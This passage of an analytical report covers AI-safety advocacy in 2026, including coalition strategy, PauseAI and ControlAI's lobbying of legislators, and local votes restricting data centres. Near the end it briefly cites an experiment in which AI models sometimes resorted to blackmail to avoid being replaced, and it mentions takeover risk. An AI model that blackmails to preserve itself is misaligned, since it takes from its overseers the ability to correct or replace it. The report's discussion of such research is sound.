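Trippenbach and colleagues explain how worry about everyday harms could lead to rules on frontier AI. Separate issues can merge into one policy agenda, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually did under the name "the environment". A government responding to a suicide linked to a chatbot might require companies to test models before release and let independent auditors check them, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They warn that governments may instead adopt only a shallow measure, such as an age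 limit for chatbots.

Britain's Online Safety Act shows that a law that starts from an everyday harm can grow, but may grow in a direction that does little about extinction. Molly Russell, who was 14, died in 2017 after Instagram had shown her large amounts of harmful material, and her father campaigned for years afterwards. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 covered far more than the posts she saw. It put general duties on platforms and created a system that ministers can extend without starting again, and it now covers AI chatbots. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament declined. However, the Act still deals with what online services show their users and doesn't regulate the training of frontier models.

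### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who warned about "crackpot protesters", also thinks that AI safety is a poor subject for a broad coalition. He expects slogans to take over such a movement, which would then fill the policy debate with "untractable or misguided proposals", as Transformer quotes him. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, similarly told Transformer he fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in "passionate people who have a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation". His example was data centres' water use, which many safety researchers think campaigners exaggerate. A safety group in such an alliance would have to either repeat a claim it thinks is wrong or correct its allies in public.

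A broad coalition can also fail because a politician can satisfy most of its members with a smaller measure. Suppose the representative who would lose 1,500 votes by backing an AI safety law now expects only half of the people who threaten to switch their votes to do so. If 500 voters worried about extinction demand the law, she expects to lose 250 votes by refusing, so she ignores them. If 4,500 parents worried about chatbots join the demand, she expects to lose 2,500 votes by refusing, so she backs the law. But she could instead pass an age limit for chatbots, which would lose her only 300 votes. If that satisfies the parents, she loses 550 votes in total, so she drops the safety law. The age limit still loses her fewer votes unless more than 1,900 of the parents refuse to settle for it.

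So the coalition helps the 500 only if enough of their allies would hold out for the same law. This favours demands that serve every group in the coalition. For instance, parents and people worried about extinction could both want independent testing before release, and a legislator could not grant it to one group without granting it to the other. The case for allying with opponents of data centres is weaker, because a council can give its residents everything they asked for by rejecting the local project.

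Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a public movement focused narrowly on AI safety would probably fail. Leicht would not build a mass movement at all, while they would build one around other harms and steer it towards general rules.

Potential allies also have their own priorities. Bhattacharya and Bera argue in *Our house is on fire*, a climate newsletter from September 2026, that people should fear climate change more than an AI apocalypse. Leman's *The energy and environmental impact of AI and how it undermines democracy* sets out Greenpeace's objections to the AI boom, which concern pollution, resource extraction and the concentration of profit and power. These groups might well support limits on AI companies, but they have less reason to use their influence to push for a treaty about superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that stopping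 the race would require AI risk to be among a country's top two or three priorities. A country could make data centres a top priority without prioritising AI risk.

### Polarisation and takeover

Another fear is that AI safety will become one party's cause, as climate change did in the United States. Even after the 2026 elections, Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate to pass most bills. Unions and environmental groups mostly lean towards the Democrats. The AI Now Institute also recommends organising against DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the Trump administration, and hopes to split Trump from his working-class voters. A Republican senator would find that coalition hard to join.

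Research on messaging gives some reason for optimism. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and they regard children's safety as a concern of both parties. *UK AI Compass* claims that some language about AI works equally well with supporters of the right-wing populist Reform UK and the left-wing Greens, though this claim comes from the survey's own publicity.

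Da Rui and Fournes's post about PauseAI describes a worse version of the takeover worry discussed earlier. AI companies might form a consortium that claims to regulate the industry, and win it a seat on the panel that decides which research may continue. They could then block everyone else's research and exempt their own as "safety" work. The companies would be more powerful, and the danger would remain. One reply in the same discussion was that even this would be less of a race than today's, because fewer developers would be competing. That is true only if the remaining companies slow down once they have fewer rivals.

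### PauseAI's answers

PauseAI mainly relies on keeping one demand to stop a broad coalition from weakening it. Felix de Simone, of PauseAI US, told Transformer that his organisation welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. On polarisation he said "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs", and he wants messages that appeal to both parties.

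Da Rui argues that a clear demand also makes tampering easier to notice, since members can compare what a government offers with what they asked for, and contrasts this with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against inequality, which drew large crowds without a clear goal. Organisation is also supposed to help members notice tampering. When a PauseAI volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a member from another country who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing. This is encouraging, but a friendly proposal in a meeting is much easier to deal with than a well-funded lobbying campaign.

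A group that admits only people who accept a pause avoids the trap in the example above, but it also gives up most of the 4,500 parents. PauseAI's members may also differ in what worries them most. A founding director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. The branch focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists, and when data centres come up, it sticks to the facts and returns to extinction. Many of its members therefore support a demand that they would not have chosen first, and we don't know how many would leave if the government offered them something else.

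The February 2026 march in London with Pull the Plug was a small test of PauseAI's approach. Working with a group focused on present harms does not seem to have changed PauseAI's demand, since PauseAI UK was still calling for a pause in November. But no politician offered the February marchers a smaller concession that would have split them, which is the kind of offer Leicht's side would expect to weaken the demand.

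### Which predictions have held up?

The message studies predicted the pattern of activity in 2026 fairly well. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, while the February march drew a few hundred people. Signing is easier than marching, so the comparison overstates the petition's advantage. Local opponents also had a council that could reject the project, which may matter as much as the message. The prediction that extinction cannot hold the public's attention has been less accurate. By September extinction was dominating the news, and PauseAI UK's November march was larger than the one in February.

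Concern about everyday harms has spilled over much less into rules for frontier AI. Campaigns against data centres have won moratoria and a Senate vote to advance protections for electricity customers. Worry about children has produced laws such as California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Neither seems to have brought the audits in the FRONTIER Act much closer. It is still early, since the Online Safety Act came six years after Molly Russell's death, but so far the results look more like the shallow measures that Trippenbach and colleagues warned about. In April the British think tank IPPR described a growing anti-AI coalition whose concerns ran from extreme risks to copyright and children's safety, according to Wired-Gov. Its members currently agree more on what they oppose than on which policies they want.

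Leicht was right that popular campaigning would produce unworkable proposals. But two of the clearest examples, the local state of emergency and the hunger striker's demand about Anthropic's lobbying, came from people focused on superintelligence. That is a reason not to blame broad coalitions in particular, though the examples support his wider doubts about a movement.

Voters have not split along party lines as much as some feared. The 86% who supported independent safety standards in September's poll must include many Republicans. Politicians are more divided. The White House, for example, opposed a Republican's safety bill in Utah. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and endorsed a local candidate in New Mexico who was fighting a $165 billion data centre. He links the two causes more visibly than anyone else in Congress, which may make Republicans warier of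 both.

September's voluntary accord is the closest thing to the predicted takeover. But it does not let the firms that signed it block their rivals' research, so it is weak evidence that anyone captured the campaigners' movement.

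## Can ordinary constituents and small groups persuade legislators directly?

PauseAI UK got most of its results in Parliament by writing to politicians and meeting them. This takes far fewer people than a large march, and constituents can explain to a legislator why she should worry about AI as well as show her that her voters do. Researchers have tested constituent contact in randomised experiments on other subjects. For AI, the best evidence comes from ControlAI, whose staff had briefed 279 legislators in several countries by March 2026.

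### From a first letter to a public commitment

PauseAI's Australian branch shows how people without political connections try to persuade legislators. One of its founding directors is a maths teacher. Contact usually begins with an email or letter asking for a meeting, and one volunteer spent about six hours on a first attempt. The branch now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and tells newcomers that contacting their MP at all matters more than the wording.

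Yanni Kyriacos, another Australian organiser, has published the email he sends to politicians. In it he says where he lives, mentions his job building startups and asks to discuss the risks of AI. But he describes his home as "just down the road from your electorate", so he can't vote for or against the politician. A letter from a constituent can be enough to get a meeting. One volunteer in Tasmania was offered one after sending a single letter, and asked a more experienced volunteer to go instead.

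Constituents often meet with staff, while donors can more easily see the politician. At a lobbying event in Washington in 2026, PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty volunteers. One volunteer found it hard to tell how the meetings had gone, because being friendly is part of a staffer's job. Staff can also say that AI is not their member's responsibility, as one told an Australian volunteer.

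Campaigners do better to ask for something that any legislator can do and that campaigners can check afterwards, such as questioning a minister. After PauseAI volunteers contacted Mark Parton, a member of the Australian Capital Territory's assembly, he asked a minister at a budget hearing about OpenAI's admission that its ChatGPT Agent could help novices develop biological weapons.

Legislators find it more awkward to refuse a request in front of an audience. The audience can also remember what they promise, which makes a public promise easier to check than goodwill expressed in a friendly meeting. In November 2025, David Pocock, an independent senator, agreed to sign the Superintelligence Statement after a volunteer publicly asked him to. The open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be done safely. PauseAI credits its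 volunteers' emails and a question at a town-hall meeting with prompting five politicians to sign.

Requests for new policy have gone less well. In September 2025 the branch's petition for mandatory independent testing and a treaty to pause frontier AI collected 168 signatures. The responsible minister declined both requests and pointed to voluntary measures. Late that year Australia announced an AI safety institute, one of the branch's three main goals, but it had joined an international network of such institutes a year earlier, so the government was probably already moving toward creating one.

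### What the field experiments found

Legislators who receive many letters in favour of a bill may have been likely to support it anyway, since campaigners often target people who might agree with them. The political scientist Daniel Bergan avoided this problem in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). He worked with two public-health groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire, and chose at random which state legislators would receive emails from the groups' supporters. The emails raised support on the decisive vote by roughly 20 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill raised support by about 12 points.

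Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) tested whether legislators would respond to learning what their constituents thought, without anyone asking them to vote a particular way. Before a special session in 2008, they surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, about 150 for each of the 70 seats in the state's House. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion, which suggests that many had been guessing what their voters wanted.

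These effects are large, but they come from state legislatures where a few messages stand out. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each representing about 3,300 people and earning $100 a year. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and has staff who sort the mail. The New Hampshire and Michigan legislators were also about to vote on a particular bill, while most AI campaigners are still trying to get a bill to a vote. Letters about AI should therefore matter most in American state legislatures, where many AI bills are already advancing. Even there, party pressure can outweigh them, as it probably did in Utah.

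The New Mexico result may be less useful to AI campaigners than it seems. Legislators there learned which side their voters were on, and national polls already show this for AI safety. Campaigners' harder task is to show that the issue matters to voters, and a constituent's email does this a little better than a survey of attitudes.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI's paid staff brief legislators and then ask them to sign a statement. When the campaigners showed a draft to several MPs and their staff, they were told that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". But *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, by one of ControlAI's advisers, reports that the briefings began in September 2024 and that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

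*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest figures. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed. Westminster accounted for 93 of them, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support it signed afterwards.

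Both writers belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of ControlAI's staff, and much of their data came from ControlAI. The number of signatures is easier to trust than the success rate, because ControlAI publishes many of the names. The success rate is also a poor guide to legislators in general, since those who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

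The signatories noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders had called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They said that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. Labour had made that promise before the 2024 election, so Labour MPs who signed were asking their own government to keep it. The signatories did not ask for a ban or a pause. lgonza considers signing a demanding request to make of a politician. It seems fairly undemanding, although attaching one's name to the word "extinction" carried some risk of ridicule in 2025.

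ControlAI also asks the public to write to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten signatures. The briefings look far more effective, but they also take much more time. If each email took two minutes, the emails took about 330 hours, or 33 to 67 hours per signature. Three advisers working full-time for 16 months would work roughly 7,500 hours, or 60 hours for each of the 125 signatures. The advisers also helped bring about debates and amendments, so the briefings still look better, but not hundreds of times better.

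lgonza describes the campaign as among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, after comparing it with eight others. The comparison that seems closest is with Zero Hour, a climate group that won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. Counting only Westminster, and starting from September 2024, ControlAI gained about 56 a year. But it used about three parliamentary staff to Zero Hour's one or two, so it may have gained fewer supporters per person employed. Zero Hour did have a much easier subject, since Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI has. It also had a famous early supporter in Boris Johnson, and most of the public already agreed with it.

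### Did government policy move?

The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. Such debates put a minister on the record but do not bind the government. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that ControlAI had helped to draft. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords as a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea.

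On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security by overriding or neutralising the human authorities responsible for it. The bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources and systems that could help someone build superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further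 without the government's support, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement, because its signatories asked for something their government did not want. But they also had new reasons to worry after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. ControlAI probably deserves much of the credit for having a bill ready and a list of sympathetic people to call.

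ControlAI has not yet won the policies it wants, since ministers have turned down both the shutdown power and the ban. The group had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham's warning in November, but the AI Security Institute's letter and the cyberattack better explain the warning's timing.

One reason may be that ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who don't decide government policy. Serving ministers have to defend that policy, so they can't easily sign a statement that criticises it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists several former ministers, including Viscount Camrose, who was once responsible for AI. Forty-six MPs spread across several parties cannot outvote a government with a large majority. When Friends of the Earth campaigned for a climate law from 2005, 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion of support, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. A coalition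 of more than 100 organisations backed that campaign, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

Companies concentrate their lobbying on the people who make the decisions. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology ministry, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry combined had 28. Industry also had seven times as many senior meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did, and Google alone had ten. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that invest in their country, so these counts do not prove undue influence. But they suggest that ministers have usually heard a different account from industry before they hear from ControlAI's supporters in Parliament.

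### Counting legislators in Washington and Ottawa

ControlAI has started to use the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one staff member briefed about 100 legislators in nine months. A series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence followed, at which ControlAI staff testified. *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group's work with bringing about the hearings. In the United States, just over one full-time equivalent met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices over a similar period.

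By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress from both parties had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, according to a count by CeSIA's Segerie. A count of 39 included 21 Democrats and 18 Republicans. Segerie writes that the number was only "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. Both claims cannot be true of the whole period, because reaching 40 at that rate would imply fewer than one member in early 2023. Growth from five members to 40 would mean a doubling about every 14 months, so the faster rate may describe only the recent past.

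Members of Congress can discuss a danger without much political harm to themselves. Segerie, a campaigner, identifies only about three who would accept such harm for the sake of safety, Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders. Hawley, a Republican, co-sponsored a bill requiring tests of frontier models while his own party's administration was moving the other way. The count rests on Segerie's own judgement of what qualifies as political harm.

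The count also predates the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, has since asked Democrats to put the ban and a pause at the top of their agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Whether she counts as a fourth is unclear, because opposing AI companies may now win a Democrat more votes than it loses.

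### Too many researchers?

Some campaigners think the field would have reached many more legislators if it had spent its money differently. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. Both men have led organisations that do advocacy, so they have an interest in seeing it funded.

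Segerie argues that governments are not using the ideas they already have. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could check for orders of dangerous sequences. The Trump administration's AI plan mentioned such checks, but the government still does not require them. Another paper on the subject would probably achieve less than another conversation with someone who could write the rule. ControlAI's adviser adds that a British parliamentarian has perhaps two to five staff, who do not have time to find and interpret technical papers.

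He also thinks persuasion takes repetition, which funders tend to treat as waste. He cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. This seems hard to reconcile with ControlAI's success rate of nearly one in two. The most likely explanation is that signing a statement requires much less of a legislator than changing priorities. If so, ControlAI's signatories may need many more meetings before they use political capital on AI.

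Segerie also complains that advocates who do get a meeting often hide what they think. About ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They worried that officials who disagreed about a risk would ignore the rest of the document. CeSIA declined to sign it. ControlAI's experience suggests that this caution is often unnecessary, at least with legislators. Experienced people warned it against using the word "extinction", and they were wrong.

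One reply is that a ratio doesn't measure what one more advocate would achieve. ControlAI's record suggests that an extra adviser could add perhaps 20 to 30 signatures a year. We don't know how many signatures it takes to change a law, and briefing backbenchers more often might not secure access to ministers.

Advocates also depend on research. In all his presentations to policymakers, Segerie uses a paper describing an experiment in which AI models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. ControlAI's adviser found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people. But one good experiment can be used in hundreds of briefings, so advocates' need for research is a reason to fund the right research, not to keep the present ratio of research to advocacy. Legislators also want to know what to do. One interrupted ControlAI's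 adviser to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Answering that well takes people who can draft laws, and they may count as researchers.

Other critics worry that advocacy could do harm. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump administration, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that early rules would lock in a bad approach. Segerie replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is close to 50%, waiting is much more dangerous than a flawed law. That is true if the law reduces the risk, but Ball objects partly because it might not. The researcher Richard Ngo has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can make things worse, for example by encouraging worried people to start AI companies. Several of OpenAI's founders were such people. Segerie accepts some of this but thinks campaigners now have enough specific proposals to avoid the problem.

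Think tanks also fear that officials will stop inviting them if they look like campaigners. Segerie says he shares this fear, because international institutions are reluctant to admit groups that only advocate. He suggests that some organisations work inside these institutions while others press from outside.

The risk of choosing the wrong allies is harder to manage. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Many people in the field supported it, but it had no Republican sponsors, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Some advocates think the order made a fairly neutral subject partisan. Others found that Republican staff in Congress were still open to reducing catastrophic risks in 2025 and mostly waiting to see what the new administration would say.

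## Why has local opposition to data centres won restrictions?

Local opponents of data centres have some advantages that campaigners for frontier AI laws lack. In Urbana, a small city in Ohio, opponents started a petition in July 2026 and won a binding ban in a vote that November. Dozens of other American towns voted for limits on the same day. The campaign group ControlAI has been briefing British politicians since 2024 and has yet to win a law.

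### Neighbours with a veto

Data centres benefit nearly everyone who uses the internet, while people who live near them bear much of the burden. Olson's problem is smaller here because a homeowner next door has a lot at stake. Ben Blomgren, who won a council seat in Farmington, Minnesota, after promising to oppose a data centre, lives about 1,000 feet from where it could be built, according to La Nación's *Voter turnout spiked in Minnesota communities linked to hyperscale data centers* (2026).

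Campaigners in small places also need few supporters to force a decision. Opponents of an $8 billion data centre in Janesville, Wisconsin, needed 3,915 signatures to get a public vote on it. The city clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative* (2026).

Most importantly, local opponents usually want to keep things as they are. A developer often has to ask a council to rezone farmland or grant a tax break, and residents can stop the project by blocking one of these requests. Veto points give AI companies the same advantage in Congress, where they make new regulation easier to block.

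Ballot measures also let opponents win even when data centres are not voters' main concern. A voter who cares more about grocery prices can choose a candidate on that issue and still vote against data centres on the same day, so opponents need only a majority that agrees with them. Most Americans also favour independent safety standards for AI, but the United States has no national referendums. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 23 states that let citizens put measures on the ballot, so campaigners for frontier AI laws could propose measures there.

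Money seems to have made little difference to these votes. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters on the November measures chose limits, although the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller spending advantage would usually have helped more.

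### From petition to ban in Urbana

In March 2026 the city council put a 12-month pause on the Urbana Technology Hub, a data centre planned by the developer Thor Equities, according to WHIO-TV's *ELECTION 2026* (2026). Thor sued to have the council consider its plan. It said it had already spent more than $19 million and that the project would bring the city $3 million a year in tax.

Nicole Nawman, who lives half a mile from the site, started a petition on 7 July to amend the city's charter to ban large data centres. She needed signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last municipal election, and she handed them in a week later, according to WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026). Another resident petitioned to remove Mayor Bill Bean, after complaints that the city had not been open about the project.

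On 3 November, 77% voted for the ban and 73% voted to remove the mayor, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The amendment prohibits data centres that draw more than 7.5 megawatts at peak. The council had paused the project before Nawman began her petition, so the petition did not stop it on its own. But the pause would have expired in the spring, whereas the charter amendment can only be undone by another public vote. The ban's effect on Thor's existing plan is less clear. State law often protects projects that have already been approved, and Thor is still fighting in court to have its plan considered.

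### When the rules already favour the developer

Opponents do worse after a council has approved a project. Piqua, also in Ohio, approved a Meta data centre in November 2025. A year later, residents voted 67% in favour of banning data centres above 25 megawatts and removed three of the five city commissioners. WHIO-TV reported that officials said it was unclear whether the ban affected Meta's project, which was already under way. WVXU expects most approved projects in Ohio to go ahead. In Minnesota, several candidates who opposed data centres won council seats, but projects there have mostly moved forward except where a court slowed them.

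In Union, Ohio, the zoning rules already allowed data centres in industrial areas, so the mayor and the developer told residents that they could not stop one. The council unanimously approved the project. Residents have since submitted about twice the signatures they needed for a vote on a ban, which would probably be in February, according to WHIO-TV's *Citizens working to recall city officials over Montgomery County data center* (2026). They also want to remove three council members, but under the city's charter that vote would have to wait until November 2027, when all three are up for re-election.

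Mason, a Michigan town of 8,000 people, shows how a successful petition can leave weaker rules behind. In November 2025 the city disclosed talks about annexing 405 acres where a company could build a $1 billion data centre. On 2 February the council created a special zone for data centres, with rules on noise, screening and distance from neighbours. Nearly everyone who spoke at the meeting opposed it, according to WKAR's *Mason passes new rules for data centers over public outcry* (2026). One resident called the ordinance "the welcome mat". Opponents collected enough signatures to suspend it, and on 16 March the council repealed it by 4 votes to 2 rather than wait for a public vote in November (FOX 47 News' *Mason City Council Votes to Repeal Data Center Ordinance* (2026)).

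The repeal did not ban data centres, so any future proposal would fall under the general manufacturing rules, which typically cover warehouses and offices. Mason officials say state law forbids them from writing rules so strict that they keep data centres out. The officials did not fully control the annexation either. The neighbouring township, which governs the land, unanimously refused to negotiate a transfer, so the landowners applied to a state commission, which scheduled a review for October (WKAR's *State sets review of annexation request* (2026)). The city then put off its new zoning rules until a new council takes office in 2027 (Roth's *Mason postpones consideration of zoning rewrite until new City Council seated* (2026)). The opponents may still be right that a special zone would have attracted developers, and the new council could write stricter rules. But for now they have gained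 only a delay, and they have given up the noise limits.

### How many places voted for limits?

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. This count is probably the best figure for that day, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same one.

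Other counts are higher. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 measures. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports 46, but that total covers the whole year. Towns that voted more than once can explain some of the remaining difference. Excluding votes to remove officials, WVXU's list for Ohio has 21 measures in 18 communities because Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land. "About 40 communities" is a safe description. Figures from election night are lower because some places had not finished counting.

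Many of the measures were milder than a ban. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial bans. In the other contests, they mostly rejected something that would have helped a developer, such as a rezoning. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) states in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but the 17 bans were in only five states.

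The votes also overstate national opposition, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where many people are already angry. In an Ohio Northern University poll, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, which is still a majority but far below the 77% of voters who chose limits in November. The movement has grown quickly. As recently as 11 August, Ballotpedia (2026) had counted only eight local measures certified for the 2026 ballot.

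### States and Congress

Opponents have found it harder to win at higher levels of government. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Michigan legislators from both parties proposed a pause of up to a year, but both parties' leaders preferred regulation, according to WVPE's *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* (2026). Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused grid approvals in August 2026. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants an immediate moratorium. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and hope for a vote in 2027.

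This is roughly what Olson's theory predicts. A governor answers to the whole state, where the neighbours of any one site are a tiny share of voters, and where businesses and unions may want the work.

Most of the proposals in Congress would make data centres pay more or disclose more. One House bill would charge them the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need, and a Senate bill would tie tax benefits to efficiency standards, according to Crowell & Moring. The permitting bill that the Senate advanced in November is more likely to pass than either. It would protect electricity customers but also speed up approval of energy projects that supply data centres. Congress could respond to the backlash over electricity bills while making data centres easier to build.

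### What towns give up

Industry groups say that communities are turning away money they need. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce cites a study by its research foundation that puts data-centre investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. Mason collects $4.3 million a year in tax, and its officials estimate that the data centre would add $7.6 million. That would be a large gain for a small town, and residents who live far from the site might reasonably want it.

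The case for data centres is weaker on jobs. According to city figures quoted in WHIO-TV's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua*, Meta's project would bring about $1 billion of investment, more than 1,000 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. That is about $10 million for each permanent job, though the jobs would pay $100,000 a year on average. In August, Meta also pledged $8 million for the city's police, fire and emergency services, but voters still approved the ban.

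Joey Andrews, a Democratic state representative in Michigan, argues that false information on social media has hidden the protections his state already has. Companies there get tax breaks only if they meet conditions such as not passing energy costs on to households. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that after the November votes, an industry group, Infrastructure for America, announced a voluntary pledge to be transparent and avoid straining local power and water. The timing suggests that the votes gave companies a reason to offer better terms, though few opponents are likely to trust a pledge that no one can enforce.

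### Does blocking data centres reduce AI risk?

Frontier models need huge numbers of chips, and the chips need buildings and power. If local opposition slowed construction enough, companies would train their largest models later, and governments would have more time to write rules.

Local bans have probably slowed AI only a little so far. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction. Even if each of the 18 communities that voted had stopped one, that would be less than a tenth of them, and a developer can often look for another town. Bans would slow AI much more if most suitable places adopted them, or if a whole state did. National Law Review suggests that limits on new building make existing data centres more valuable, which helps their owners.

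Local bans are also poorly suited to making models safer. Most caps limit megawatts because residents worry about the grid. A 25-megawatt data centre could run about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, if each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the data centre would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over five months. A town with a 25-megawatt cap would allow this data centre but refuse one that used more power only to store photographs. The caps do rule out the much larger sites that companies want for their biggest training runs, but they do not require anyone to test a model.

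Local restrictions also do little about electricity prices, since a data centre in the next county may draw on the same grid. The backlash can also hit projects that have nothing wrong with them. William Lawrence, a Democrat just elected to Congress from the Mason area, says that anger over data centres has spread to clean energy and transmission lines in his district. He made opposition to data centres his main issue, so he has little reason to invent this.

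The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, makes the broader case against moratoria in *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026). The paper calls them blunt measures that respond to political pressure without fixing the underlying problems, and warns that they shift economic and strategic advantage to other countries. It compares them to the reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which contributed to decades of stagnation and left the world with higher emissions. It wants governments to plan for the demand instead, for example by getting data centres to generate or store power on site. The institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, which is expanding its data centres, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

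The nuclear comparison works well for energy policy but less well for AI risk. Countries that gave up nuclear power often burned more coal and gas, so caution about one danger made another worse. Someone who thinks frontier AI might kill everyone would see a long delay as a benefit, unless the work simply moved to a country with weaker rules. The institute assumes that frontier development will continue whatever any one country does. That is a serious objection to a national moratorium, though a weaker one in the United States, which has more AI data centres than any other country. A town's ban is unlikely to push the work abroad, because the developer will usually try another American town first.

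### From a data centre to a pause

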